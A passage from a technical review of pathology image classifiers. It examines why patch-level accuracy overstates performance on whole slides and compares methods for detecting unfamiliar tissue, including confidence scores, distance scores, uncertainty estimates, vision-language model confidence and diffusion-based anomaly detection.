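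These models learned from slide labels, without a curated patch set. Bladder was probably on few or none of their training slides, so they had little chance to learn to ignore it. Foreign patches often received more attention than the average patch of the patient's own tissue, so attention did not filter out unfamiliar tissue.

### A controlled experiment on breast cancer slides

None of these studies measures how much of the error on whole slides comes from tissue missing in training, and published scores can't show this either. The BACH challenge, a public competition on breast cancer images, had one part for single images and another for whole slides, with the same four classes of normal, benign, in situ and invasive tissue. In the first part, entries gave each image one label and were scored on the share of correct labels. In the second, entries labelled every point of a slide and lost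 more for confusing distant classes, such as normal and invasive, than for confusing neighbouring ones. A drop from the first score to the second could therefore reflect the change in task and scoring as well as the effect of whole slides.

Ciga and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training the same type of network with and without extra tissue and testing each version on both patches and slides. The original training set, from the BreastPathQ challenge, contained 2,394 patches from 69 slides of breast tissue removed after drug treatment. The patch test used 1,106 more images from the same challenge. The slide test used 50 other slides from ten patients. Three pathologists had outlined the tumour bed on these slides, which is the smallest convex region that contains all remaining cancer cells.

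The extra tissue came from the 69 training slides. Their tumour beds were already outlined, and everything outside an outline was free of cancer by definition, so nobody had to label it. This tissue yielded 1.4 million patches, and Ciga and colleagues used two ways to select 21,000 of them. One was to draw patches at random. The other was to use a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, group similar lists into 3,000 clusters and take seven patches from each cluster.

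Clustering makes rare kinds of patch more likely to enter the training set. If a type of ink mark appears on one patch in 10,000, the 1.4 million patches include 140 examples, and a random draw of 21,000 will pick up about two. If the marks form their own cluster, the training set gets seven. Ordinary stroma, which may fill hundreds of thousands of patches, contributes thousands to a random draw but only seven for each cluster it occupies.

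Tumour extent is a strict test of such a classifier because a single false alarm outside the tumour bed can inflate it. Ciga and colleagues measured the longest line across the bed and the longest line at right angles to it, multiplied the two lengths and took the square root. A bed 10 mm long and 6 mm wide has an extent of about 7.7 mm. If the classifier mistakes a speck of ink 10 mm beyond one end for cancer, the measured length becomes 20 mm and the extent rises to about 11 mm.

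The table compares the three versions. All used the same small network, and training sampled the rarer class more often to balance the classes. Overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the predicted and true tumour beds match exactly.

| Cancer-free patches added | Patch accuracy | Cancer-free slides called cancerous | Average error in extent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 8 of 8 | 15.25 mm | 30% |
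| 21,000 at random | 96.3% | 5 of 8 | 3.18 mm | 57% |
| 21,000 from clusters | 92.6% | 2 of 8 | 1.69 mm | 75% |

The version with the worst patch score did best on slides. The one with the best patch score predicted cancer on every cancer-free slide, and its average error was larger than the average tumour bed, which measured 14.5 mm. Ciga and colleagues examined its predictions and found that it failed on red blood cells and scanner faults such as shadows, neither of which occurs in BreastPathQ.

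The paper's abstract reports a smaller improvement, from 62.5% to 25% false positives, because it compares clustering with random sampling rather than with no extra tissue. It also claims a 53% reduction in the error in tumour extent, but the error fell from 3.18 mm to 1.69 mm, which is 53% of the original error and so a 47% reduction.

Adding cancer-free tissue seems to help reliably. Ciga and colleagues repeated the comparison with four ways of balancing the classes. Without the extra tissue, the error in extent was always above 14 mm and every cancer-free slide counted as cancerous. With it, the error never exceeded 3.6 mm.

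The evidence that clustering is better than random sampling is much weaker. Random sampling gave the smaller error in extent under two of the four balancing methods, and the difference between two and five false alarms on eight slides could easily be chance. The 20 slides in this comparison also seem to be the ones set aside for choosing settings, since their number exactly matches the 40% reserved for that purpose. If so, the best row in the table somewhat overstates how well the method would do on new slides.

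On 26 further slides, a larger network trained with clustered tissue had an average error of 2.33 mm, while the three pathologists' outlines differed from the one they agreed on by 0.79 to 1.65 mm. The network classified one of the seven cancer-free slides as cancerous, and each pathologist had made the same mistake on that slide before they reviewed it together. Ciga and colleagues did not report results on these slides for the version trained without the extra tissue, so the results confirm that the final system works but not how much the extra tissue contributed.

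Missing tissue was only one source of false alarms. Even with clustered tissue in the training set, the larger network classified seven of the eight cancer-free slides as cancerous when its windows did not overlap. When each window overlapped the next by half and the software averaged the outputs, the number fell to two and the error in extent dropped from 9.38 mm to 1.52 mm. More overlap did not improve the results further. Apparently, a single odd view of a patch can trigger a false alarm that averaging with other views of the same spot would prevent.

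### Why patch scores moved the other way

Ciga and colleagues attribute the fall in patch accuracy to the contents of the patch test. The extra tissue forced the network to learn a more complicated boundary between cancer and everything else, and a test set without that tissue cannot measure the benefit. On this account, the 98.7% score came from a network specialised for a narrow test.

The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the rise in false alarms. Training on thousands of additional cancer-free patches should make a network miss more tumours, and misses did rise, from 7 to 23 among 875 tumour patches. But false alarms rose far more steeply, from 7 to 58 among 231 cancer-free patches. The balancing method may be partly responsible. In the original set, cancer-free patches were the minority and were repeated more often in training to compensate. After the additions, tumour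 patches were the minority, and each appeared 11 times per training round, while each cancer-free patch appeared only twice. That would make the network more likely to label doubtful patches as tumour. Ciga and colleagues did not test this, and they report patch results only for this one balancing method.

A patch score can also be high for reasons unrelated to tissue. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, examined the colorectal set described at the start of this report and found unsuitable colour correction and severe JPEG compression faults that differed from class to class. JPEG is a file format that saves space by simplifying an image in small square blocks. Rodrigues et al. (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, followed up and described oversaturated colours, uneven distortions and colour signatures that vary with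 the class.

A network can use such differences as a shortcut. Suppose the makers of a dataset had compressed the muscle patches more heavily than the stroma patches. Muscle and stroma are hard to tell apart by their fibres, but a network could separate them by detecting the edges of compression blocks. Its score would stay high on any test set with the same flaw. A scanner compresses all the tissue on a whole slide in the same way, so the shortcut would disappear or, worse, favour the same class everywhere.

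It is hard to say how much of the published 98.7% and 94.3% depends on shortcuts. *Persistent Homology and Gabor Features Reveal Inconsistencies* (Brito-Pacheco, Ibadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used colorectal training and test sets also differ from each other. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces a newer colorectal dataset, reports that in early experiments, models trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K or on a second public set reached less than 90% accuracy on independent patches from Stanford. Shortcuts may explain part of that drop, but so may differences in stain, scanner or class boundaries. The Stanford images were also patches, so the result shows how changing laboratories affects accuracy, but not how unlabelled tissue does.

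These flaws still matter because researchers use the dataset to compare recent models. *Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology* (2025) uses the standard training and test patches to evaluate pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. Better embeddings could make a classifier less sensitive to stain or help it recognise rare tissue, but scores on these patches can't show whether they do, because every test patch belongs to one of the nine trained classes and the files may contain clues to some of the answers. Chen and colleagues did not test foundation models, but they cite evidence that differences between laboratories can still affect even models trained on large and varied collections.

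### A class called "other"

Ciga and colleagues could put their extra tissue into the existing "no cancer" class, but a classifier that only distinguishes a cancer from a harmless growth has no such class. In *Region of Interest Detection in Melanocytic Skin Tumor Whole Slide Images*, Cui, Miedema and colleagues (2022) added a third class, "other", to a classifier meant to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from nevus, a harmless mole. They argue that with only two classes, the network would label ordinary tissue as melanoma or nevus, and those labels would affect the slide's diagnosis.

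These classifiers can misdiagnose a slide because each patch they label melanoma or nevus counts as one vote, and the majority decides the diagnosis. Suppose a slide has 300 patches of nevus and 2,000 of ordinary skin. If a two-class network labels all the nevus patches correctly but calls 60% of the ordinary skin patches melanoma, melanoma wins by 1,200 votes to 1,100. If the network instead assigns all the ordinary skin patches to a third class, only the 300 correct nevus votes remain.

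Collecting examples for this class took more work than in the breast study. Pathologists had marked tumour on some slices of tissue but not on others, so a patch outside the marks could still be melanoma. Cui and colleagues therefore chose the "other" patches by hand. For a fuller version of the study, also titled *Region of Interest Detection in Melanocytic Skin Tumor Whole Slide Images*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 134 slides, and it correctly diagnosed 24 of 26 test slides (92.3%). CLAM, an attention-based method trained on slide labels alone, reached 69.2%.

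That gap does not measure the value of the "other" class, because the patch classifier also learned from the pathologists' marks and CLAM did not. Neither version of the study compares a three-class classifier with a two-class one. The reason for adding the third class is convincing, and the breast experiment supports it indirectly, but the effect of the third class on melanoma slides is unknown.

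The later version made two errors, both nevi that it classified as melanoma. One was an unusual type that is also hard for pathologists. The other was routine, and Cui and colleagues suspect that its colour misled the network. Melanoma regions in their data were usually dark and nevus regions light, and this slide had dark areas outside the nevus. The network should have assigned those areas to the "other" class, but it had apparently not learned from that class's hand-picked examples that dark tissue can be ordinary.

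An "other" class has no natural boundary. Muscle patches resemble each other, but ink, nerve and folded fat have little in common except that they don't belong in the remaining classes. The network learns to recognise the examples it was given, so it will usually label similar material correctly. It will also label some dissimilar material correctly, as happened with the cartilage slides in the brain study. But a patch unlike anything in training can still be assigned to any class, because "other" is just one more label in the same softmax.

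Automatic sampling reduces the work of finding examples, but it finds only what is in the slides it samples. From the 21,000 breast-slide patches, a network can learn about shadows from one scanner, but not about a different marker pen or a new type of scanner fault at another hospital. Rare diseases are even harder to cover. Faust and colleagues note that there are more than 100 types of brain tumour, some of which a pathologist may see once in a decade or once in a career. Few hospitals could collect enough slides of each, and the list of diseases keeps changing.

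Extra classes can also take patches away from the original ones. Fell and colleagues trained their blood and mucus filter on few slides because detailed annotation took several hours per slide, and partly as a result, the filter wrongly removed some pale tissue. Chen and colleagues compared their three-class breast network with HistoROI, a quality-control classifier that has separate classes for artefacts and miscellaneous tissue. On patches of normal breast, HistoROI correctly labelled 80% of epithelium, 91% of stroma and 72% of fat, while their network correctly labelled 87%, 94% and 96%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their more careful annotations explain the difference on stroma and fat. HistoROI could also wrongly assign patches to its extra classes, since nothing in this test belonged in them. Its training tissue and network were different too, so the comparison cannot separate these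 causes.

How a classifier handles a patch labelled "other" matters as much as the label itself. Ignoring the patch is right if it shows ink or ordinary skin, but dangerous if it shows a rare cancer. In the melanoma study, patches labelled "other" don't count toward the slide's result, so an unlisted cancer in that class would be left out. If the breast study's classifier labelled such a cancer "no cancer", the slide could be classified as healthy. With Faust and colleagues' "undefined" result, a pathologist at least knows that something on the slide needs a closer look.

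## Patch benchmarks of confidence and distance scores

Developers can add a rule for refusing patches after training a classifier, as Faust and colleagues did with their map of nearest neighbours. Most such rules use a post-hoc score, which needs only the finished network and sometimes its training patches. Reconstruction and one-class models, by contrast, need separate training. In the formulas below, a high score always means the patch is familiar.

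### Scores from the classifier's output

Three common scores use only the network's logits, the raw values *a*₁ to *a*ₙ that it assigns to its *n* classes.

- The maximum softmax probability is the largest softmax output *p*ₖ.
- The maximum logit is the largest *a*ₖ.
- The negative energy is *T* · log(exp(*a*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*a*ₙ/*T*)), where the temperature *T* is a setting, often 1.

The maximum softmax probability is low when several classes compete for a patch. The maximum logit and the negative energy also fall when no class fits well. In the earlier three-class example, one patch had raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, and another had −5, −8 and −9. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.936. Their maximum logits are 5 and −5, and their negative energies are 5.07 and −4.93, so a threshold of zero on either score would accept the first patch and refuse the second.

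With *T* = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy, so the overall level of the raw scores cancels. The negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log *n* for *n* classes, or about 2.2 for nine, so the two usually rank patches in much the same order.

Training does not force raw scores to be low on unfamiliar tissue. They may be low if the tissue lacks the features the network associates with any class. But nerve is fibrous, and if the network recognises muscle by its fibres, a patch of nerve could get a high raw score for muscle and pass all three tests.

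### Distances to the training patches

Distance scores use the embedding *z*, usually taken from the layer just before the raw scores. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class form an elliptical cloud. Developers compute the mean *μ*ₖ of each class and a covariance matrix *Σ*, usually shared by all classes, which records how far the embeddings spread in each direction. The score is

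−minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ),

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the normal spread.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently among muscle patches with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. Patch A differs from the muscle mean by 4 in the first number only, and patch B differs by 2 in the second only. Patch A is farther from the mean by ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1, while patch B's is 4, because muscle often varies by 4 in the first number but almost never by 2 in the second. Mahalanobis distance can expose unfamiliar tissue through features that the final layer ignores because they do not help separate the trained classes.

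The elliptical cloud describes a mixed class such as debris poorly. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales every embedding to length one and uses the negative distance to the *k*-th nearest training embedding as the score. With *k* = 1, a single odd training patch can make an unfamiliar patch look familiar, whereas *k* = 15 requires 15 such patches nearby. Oh and colleagues set *k* to about 2.5 times the number of classes. They also point out that distance scores need the embeddings and the training data, which a commercial product may not expose and a hospital may have to keep confidential.

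Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines both kinds of information. It finds the directions in which training embeddings vary least and measures how far a new embedding extends along them. It treats the result as the raw score of an extra, imaginary class, then combines that score with the energy of the real classes.

### Repeated predictions and distance-aware networks

Another approach is to check whether slightly different networks agree. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and averages several runs. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, averaged ten runs per image. This raised the time per image from 0.19 to 1.46 milliseconds for one of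 their classifiers.

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, which usually differ more than dropout runs do but take more compute to train. An ensemble can measure two kinds of uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are equal across classes. Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the average entropy of the individual networks, so it measures only their disagreement. If two networks both give muscle and stroma 50% each, total uncertainty is 1 bit and epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one gives muscle 95% and the other gives stroma 95%, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.71 bits of it are epistemic.

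In theory, ambiguous patches produce the first pattern and unfamiliar patches produce the second. But networks trained on the same patches can agree on a wrong answer, and then both measures are low.

A multi-head network is a kind of ensemble whose members, called heads, share the early layers and make separate predictions. It needs less computation than an ensemble of separate networks. Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained theirs with a "meta-loss". Such losses usually give the most weight to the head that did best on each example, so that the heads learn to differ.

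The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to make a single network sensitive to the distance between inputs. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which turn an input *h* into *h* + *g*(*h*). Spectral normalisation limits how much the weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. If *g* multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most *α* < 1, inputs a distance *d* apart will be between (1 − *α*)*d* and (1 + *α*)*d* apart after the block. Two different images therefore cannot end up with the same embedding.

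The limits become loose in deep networks. With *α* = 0.5, a distance of 1 can become anything from 0.004 to 26 after eight blocks. The argument also does not cover blocks that shrink the image.

SNGP then replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which returns a raw score for each class and a variance *v* that grows as the embedding moves away from the training data. A common correction divides the raw scores by √(1 + π*v*/8) before the softmax. With raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, a variance of 20 lowers the top probability from 94% to about 62%. Unlike the post-hoc scores, SNGP requires changing and retraining the network.

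### Recognising tissue the classifier never learned

Linmans and colleagues trained their multi-head network and other networks to tell normal lymph nodes from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymph nodes containing lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that was missing from the training data. The best multi-head network separated normal tissue from lymphoma with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.868 for a deep ensemble and 0.865 for dropout. The meta-loss itself raised the AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.887. The study predates the nearest-neighbour score and ViM, so it does not compare the multi-head network with them.

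Oh and colleagues used the withheld-class design described earlier to compare nine post-hoc scores and an ensemble of four networks. They tested them on NCT-CRC-HE-100K and on BreakHis, which contains images of eight breast tumour types. The table shows AUROCs for withheld colorectal classes, averaged over three choices of withheld classes, with ten training runs per choice. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs. The ensemble column uses total uncertainty.

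| Network and pretraining | Max. softmax | Max. logit | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 0.566 | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.578 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.873 | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled pathology patches | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.873 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
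| ConvNeXt-S, labelled pathology patches | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.894 |

The Mahalanobis score depends most on the backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the embeddings. It does eight points worse than the maximum softmax probability with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but six points better when the same architecture is pretrained on unlabelled pathology patches. Oh and colleagues also pretrained four architectures on labelled patches from 32 cancer types. The Mahalanobis score does six to nine points better than the softmax on three of them, but four points worse on ResNet-50 despite the pathology pretraining. They do not explain the difference.

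ViM is more reliable. Across all 14 combinations of architecture and pretraining, it did worse than the maximum softmax probability only twice on the colorectal classes, each time by less than a point, and once on the breast tumours, with a network that labelled only 44% of the familiar images correctly. The nearest-neighbour score did better than the softmax probability in all 14 combinations on colorectal tissue but worse in 5 on breast tumours, so its good colorectal results may not carry over to another organ.

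Some of these AUROCs may be too high because of the faults in NCT-CRC-HE-100K. If each class has its own colour and compression signature, a distance score could detect a withheld class by that signature rather than by its tissue.

### Catching mistakes on familiar tissue

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the same scores could find mistakes on patches from classes seen in training. They degraded the test patches with artificial blur, colour changes, digitisation faults and artefacts, and kept the original labels. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranked errors below correct answers. The ratio is 100% for a perfect ranking and zero for a random one.

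The ranking of scores reversed on the colorectal patches, where the maximum softmax probability did better than both ViM and the Mahalanobis score in all 14 combinations. With ConvNeXt-S, the network on which ViM and Mahalanobis had done best, softmax achieved 64%, compared with 41% for ViM and 38% for Mahalanobis. However, ViM won on the breast images with the three ResNet-50 networks pretrained on unlabelled pathology patches.

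A plausible reason for this is that the network usually makes mistakes on known tissue where two classes are hard to separate, and its final layer measures that difficulty. A blurred patch may be far from the training data and still have an obvious label, so its distance is less useful for predicting whether the network labeled it correctly. This is the difference between ambiguity and novelty from the discussion of Chow's rule.

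Oh and colleagues suggest using ViM and the maximum softmax probability together, and find that the pair performs about as well as an ensemble with much less computation. But if each score's threshold keeps 95% of familiar patches, the pair may refuse up to 10% of them.

For ensembles, total uncertainty often worked better than epistemic uncertainty even on withheld classes, although only epistemic uncertainty is meant to detect novelty. Oh and colleagues call this a contradiction. In practice, an ensemble that detects withheld classes well may also refuse many patches that are merely ambiguous.

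### New tissue and new scanners

A detector can also get a high AUROC by recognising a scanner. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 post-hoc methods on three medical benchmarks, one of which uses pathology images. The pathology classifier learned from small crops of single cells from 50 slides of one tumour type. Some of the cells were dividing, and others only looked like dividing cells. The unfamiliar images came from other human and canine tumours and from two datasets with a different stain or preparation.

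Some of the other tumours came from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining method. The table shows these separately from the rest, with AUROCs from the *OpenMIBOOD* supplement averaged over the datasets in each group. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score combines distances from several layers of the network instead of using only the last embedding.

| Test images compared with training | Multi-layer Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Energy | Max. softmax |
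|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tumour type, different scanner or stain | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.545 | 0.534 |
| Other tumours, different scanner or stain | 0.995 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| Other tumours, same scanner and stain | 0.726 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.579 | 0.569 |
| Other stain or preparation altogether | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.809 |

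The multi-layer score detects unfamiliar tissue almost perfectly, but less well when the scanner and stain match those of the training images. It also flags the tumour type used in training when imaging conditions change, even though the trained labels should still apply. Early layers respond to colour and fine texture, which probably explains both results. The detector could therefore reject nearly every slide at a hospital that upgraded its scanner.

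The single-layer distance scores also lose their lead over the softmax when the scanner and stain match. They all score around 0.57, which is not much better than guessing. But they may not need to detect a difference between tumours. A dividing cell in a dog's tumour is still a dividing cell, so a classifier that finds dividing cells could label it correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues call the change of tumour type a semantic shift, but for this classifier it looks closer to a covariate shift.

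The benchmark's FPR95 values are multiples of 1/251, and the familiar test set has 251 crops, so the values apparently measure the share of familiar crops wrongly flagged. If so, catching 95% of crops from other tumours would mean wrongly flagging 84% of familiar crops with ViM and 92% with the maximum softmax probability.

On average, embedding-only methods beat output-only methods in all three medical benchmarks, which cover tissue, surgical video and brain scans. The order differed on ImageNet. For unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training classes, the maximum softmax probability reached 0.760, while the ordinary and multi-layer Mahalanobis scores reached 0.554 and 0.545. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that findings from natural images do not transfer to medical ones. Oh and colleagues had been more optimistic, because their AUROCs fell in the range usual for natural images.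 The two conclusions are compatible, since detection can be about equally hard in both fields even if different scores do best.

Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on separate validation examples of unfamiliar data, which may also have helped some methods. A hospital can't do this tuning if it doesn't know what unfamiliar tissue it will receive.

Meleti and Nirschl tested SNGP mainly on images from different fields than the training images. They trained one classifier on white blood cells and another on amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They used the two colorectal sets by Kather and colleagues only as foreign data. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each foreign set from the training set, with the maximum softmax probability as the score.

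| Training images | Foreign images | Ordinary network | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal, 2018 set | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques, another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Amyloid plaques | Colorectal, 2018 set | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |

The ordinary blood-cell network was more confident on colon tissue than on blood cells, so its AUROC was below 0.5. SNGP corrected this almost completely, took only slightly longer per image, and was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on blood cells. This makes it useful protection against sending an image to the wrong classifier. The amyloid-trained SNGP did less well but still outperformed the ordinary network on every foreign set except the other amyloid dataset.

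The result on the other amyloid dataset may not be a failure, because both datasets have the same labels. Meleti and Nirschl do not report whether the classifier labelled those images correctly, so it is unclear how many it should have refused. They also did not compare SNGP with any distance score. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score might separate blood cells from colon tissue just as well without retraining.

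Dropout added little over an ordinary network in these tests. It also added little on the pathology benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD*, where its AUROC for other tumours was 0.558, compared with 0.559 for the maximum softmax probability.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A vision-language model can output its confidence as text, so a hospital could use that confidence without access to raw scores or embeddings. Sinhal and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemma-3, the general-purpose model on which it is based. To simulate referral to a specialist, they set aside the 15% of patches on which each model was least confident. They did the same with their 18-layer network, using its softmax probability as the confidence score.

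| Model | Patches | Accuracy on all | Accuracy after setting aside 15% | Share of errors set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | PathMNIST validation | 40.6% | 40.7% | about 15% |
| Gemma-3 | PathMNIST validation | 35.5% | 40.4% | about 21% |
| 18-layer network | PathMNIST test | 91.1% | 96.3% | about 65% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracies, and setting aside patches at random would give 15%. Gemma-3's least confident answers were wrong about 92% of the time. The model made so many errors that even a perfect ranking could have caught only 23% of them by setting aside 15% of patches, so its low accuracy limited the benefit more than its confidence scores did. The trained network gained much more because most of its labels were correct.

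MedGemma's failure depended on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen the original prompt for how well the model labelled tissue, without checking its confidence. Adding an instruction to lower confidence on ambiguous patches reduced the average only from 95.18% to 95.11%. A restructured prompt with step-by-step rules raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to 0.61 on the validation patches and 0.65 on the test patches, but lowered accuracy to about 27% on both sets.

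Agreement between prompts was a better signal, for much the same reason that agreement between models in an ensemble is. When five versions of the prompt produced the same label, MedGemma was correct 78% of the time on the validation patches. When three or more answers differed from the most common label, that label was correct only 18% of the time. However, the answers were unanimous on only 11% of patches, and most of the signal came from whether the restructured prompt agreed with the others.

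All the real patches belonged to the nine listed classes, so these results concern wrong labels on known tissue. A small control test hints at how a model might handle unfamiliar inputs. Sinhal and colleagues sent MedGemma the five prompts without any image, and it answered "normal colon mucosa" four times and the tumour class once. Gemma-3 named something outside the list, such as blood vessels or fungal hyphae, on only eight of 17,184 patches, each time with a stated confidence of at least 90%. A model that can write any answer can still behave like a closed-set classifier when the prompt gives it a list.

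### What counts as unfamiliar in these tests

None of these studies measures detection on a representative sample of non-characteristic regions. The table compares the studies' unfamiliar inputs with the four kinds of region described earlier.

| Study | Unfamiliar inputs | Closest kind of region |
|---|---|---|
| Linmans and colleagues | Lymph nodes with lymphoma | Missing disease |
| Oh and colleagues | Withheld tissue classes and breast tumour types | Unlabelled tissue and missing disease, in curated images |
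| *OpenMIBOOD*, pathology part | Cells from other tumours, stains and preparations | Missing disease, in part |
| Meleti and Nirschl | Datasets from other laboratories, organs and stains | None |
| Sinhal and colleagues | None apart from the control images | None |

The lymphoma test comes closest to a clinical problem, because a pathologist could well receive such a lymph node. Tests on foreign organs and stains are much easier. Oh and colleagues criticise earlier pathology benchmarks for using such tests, citing comparisons of prostate with colon and of H&E with other dyes. A colon classifier rarely receives a blood smear but regularly receives nerves and folds with the same stain as the surrounding tissue.

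None of these tests include real folds and tissue borders as a separate group. Oh and colleagues added artificial artefacts only to clear patches of known tissue, so every altered patch still had a correct label. Borders may need different scores. A patch that is half muscle and half stroma can have an embedding close to both classes, so a distance score may accept it, whereas the softmax should give it low confidence. For a fold with dark parallel lines, the softmax could confidently predict muscle while the distance score rejects the patch. These are reasonable guesses, but testing them would require a benchmark that includes such patches.

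### The 20,000-patch slide with a detector

A detector with an FPR95 of 30% raised the precision of the tumour labels from 32% to 58% on the invented slide from earlier, which has 12,200 familiar and 7,800 unfamiliar patches. Suppose a better detector has an FPR95 of 20%, and its decisions again do not depend on the classifier's label. It rejects 610 of the familiar patches (5%) and accepts 1,560 of the unfamiliar ones (20%).

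About 181 of the 190 correct tumour labels remain, along with 11 false ones on familiar tissue and 78 on unfamiliar tissue, which gives a precision of 67%. The detector has sent 6,850 patches, about a third of the slide, to a person.

An FPR95 of 20% would be good compared with the results of Oh and colleagues' colorectal test. They do not report FPR95, but AUROC gives an estimate of it if familiar and unfamiliar scores are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an FPR95 of 20% requires an AUROC of about 0.96. The next table applies the same assumption to the ConvNeXt-S results.

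| Detector | Unfamiliar patches accepted | False tumour labels on unfamiliar tissue | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 390 | 32% |
| AUROC 0.862 (maximum softmax probability) | about 54% | about 211 | about 45% |
| AUROC 0.928 (ViM) | about 34% | about 133 | about 56% |
| AUROC 0.96 | 20% | 78 | 67% |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because real scores rarely follow such neat curves and the unfamiliar tissue on a slide may be harder or easier to detect than the withheld classes.

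The assumption that rejection does not depend on the label matters just as much. A detector based on softmax confidence will tend to accept the unfamiliar patches that the classifier most confidently calls tumour. With the 20% detector's overall acceptance rate for unfamiliar patches unchanged, precision would fall to 52% if it accepted 40% of the 390 false tumour patches and rise to 85% if it accepted only 5% of them.

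There is a similar risk with the familiar patches. A threshold that keeps 95% of them can still reject 610. The slide has only 200 tumour patches, so if the tumour looks unusual, the detector could reject all 200 and still meet its 95% target.

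## Anomaly detectors trained on ordinary tissue

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary tissue looks like and flags patches that differ from it. It needs no examples of the diseases it should find, which suits pathology because ordinary tissue is easier to collect than examples of rare diseases. But the detector measures only how unusual a patch is, so it can flag harmless tissue that looks odd and miss disease that looks almost normal.

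### Restoring a patch from noise

Reconstruction detectors compress or damage a patch, rebuild it with a network and compare the result with the original. The network is trained only on ordinary tissue, so it should rebuild anything else poorly. An autoencoder, an older type, compresses the patch into a short list of numbers and expands it again. A diffusion model adds random noise to the patch and then removes it.

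To train a diffusion model, software mixes each ordinary patch *x* with random noise *ε*:

noisy patch = √*b* · *x* + √(1 − *b*) · *ε*.

The setting *b* lies between 0 and 1. If the pixel values and the noise have the same spread, the image has nine times the power of the noise at *b* = 0.9 and one ninth of it at *b* = 0.1. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy patch and the noise level. It can then turn noise into plausible tissue by repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it.

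Testing a new patch takes three steps:

1. Add noise up to a chosen level.
2. Run the network repeatedly until it has removed the noise.
3. Measure the difference between the restored patch and the original, for instance by averaging the squared difference over all pixels.

The result depends on the noise level. Suppose a lymph node patch contains a few large tumour cells among small lymphocytes. With little noise, the tumour cells remain visible and the network restores them, so the error is small. With more noise, only dark smudges remain, and the network replaces them with lymphocytes, which produces a large error. With too much noise, the original patch is lost, so the network generates a new piece of lymph node with its cells in different places. The error is then large even for an ordinary patch.

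In *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024), Linmans, Raya and colleagues tested such a detector, AnoDDPM, on all the test slides of Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The model replaced anomalous tissue with more benign-looking tissue, as the method requires. Its best AUROCs on two patch-level tasks were 0.941 and 0.869, higher than those of the other detectors trained without labels, but networks trained on labelled examples did clearly better. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a threshold that kept 95% of familiar patches would accept about 28% of the unfamiliar ones on the first task and about 52% on the second.

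According to *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, comparing an original image with its restored version pixel by pixel is too sensitive to edges and background, and misses differences in what the image shows. Some detectors therefore compare embeddings of the two images. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* adds that applying diffusion to entire images takes a lot of computation and is often insensitive to small or subtle anomalies. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) also object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* that a reconstruction model must be retrained whenever the definition of ordinary data changes.

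The definition of ordinary tissue determines what the detector finds. *DiffusionQC* (2026) treats slide artefacts as the anomalies and trains on artefact-free regions, which annotators only need to outline roughly. It performed at least as well as a leading artefact detector that needed far more training resources, and gave reasonable results on new stains with types of artefact it had never seen. If a detector meant to find disease flagged the same artefacts, they would be false alarms.

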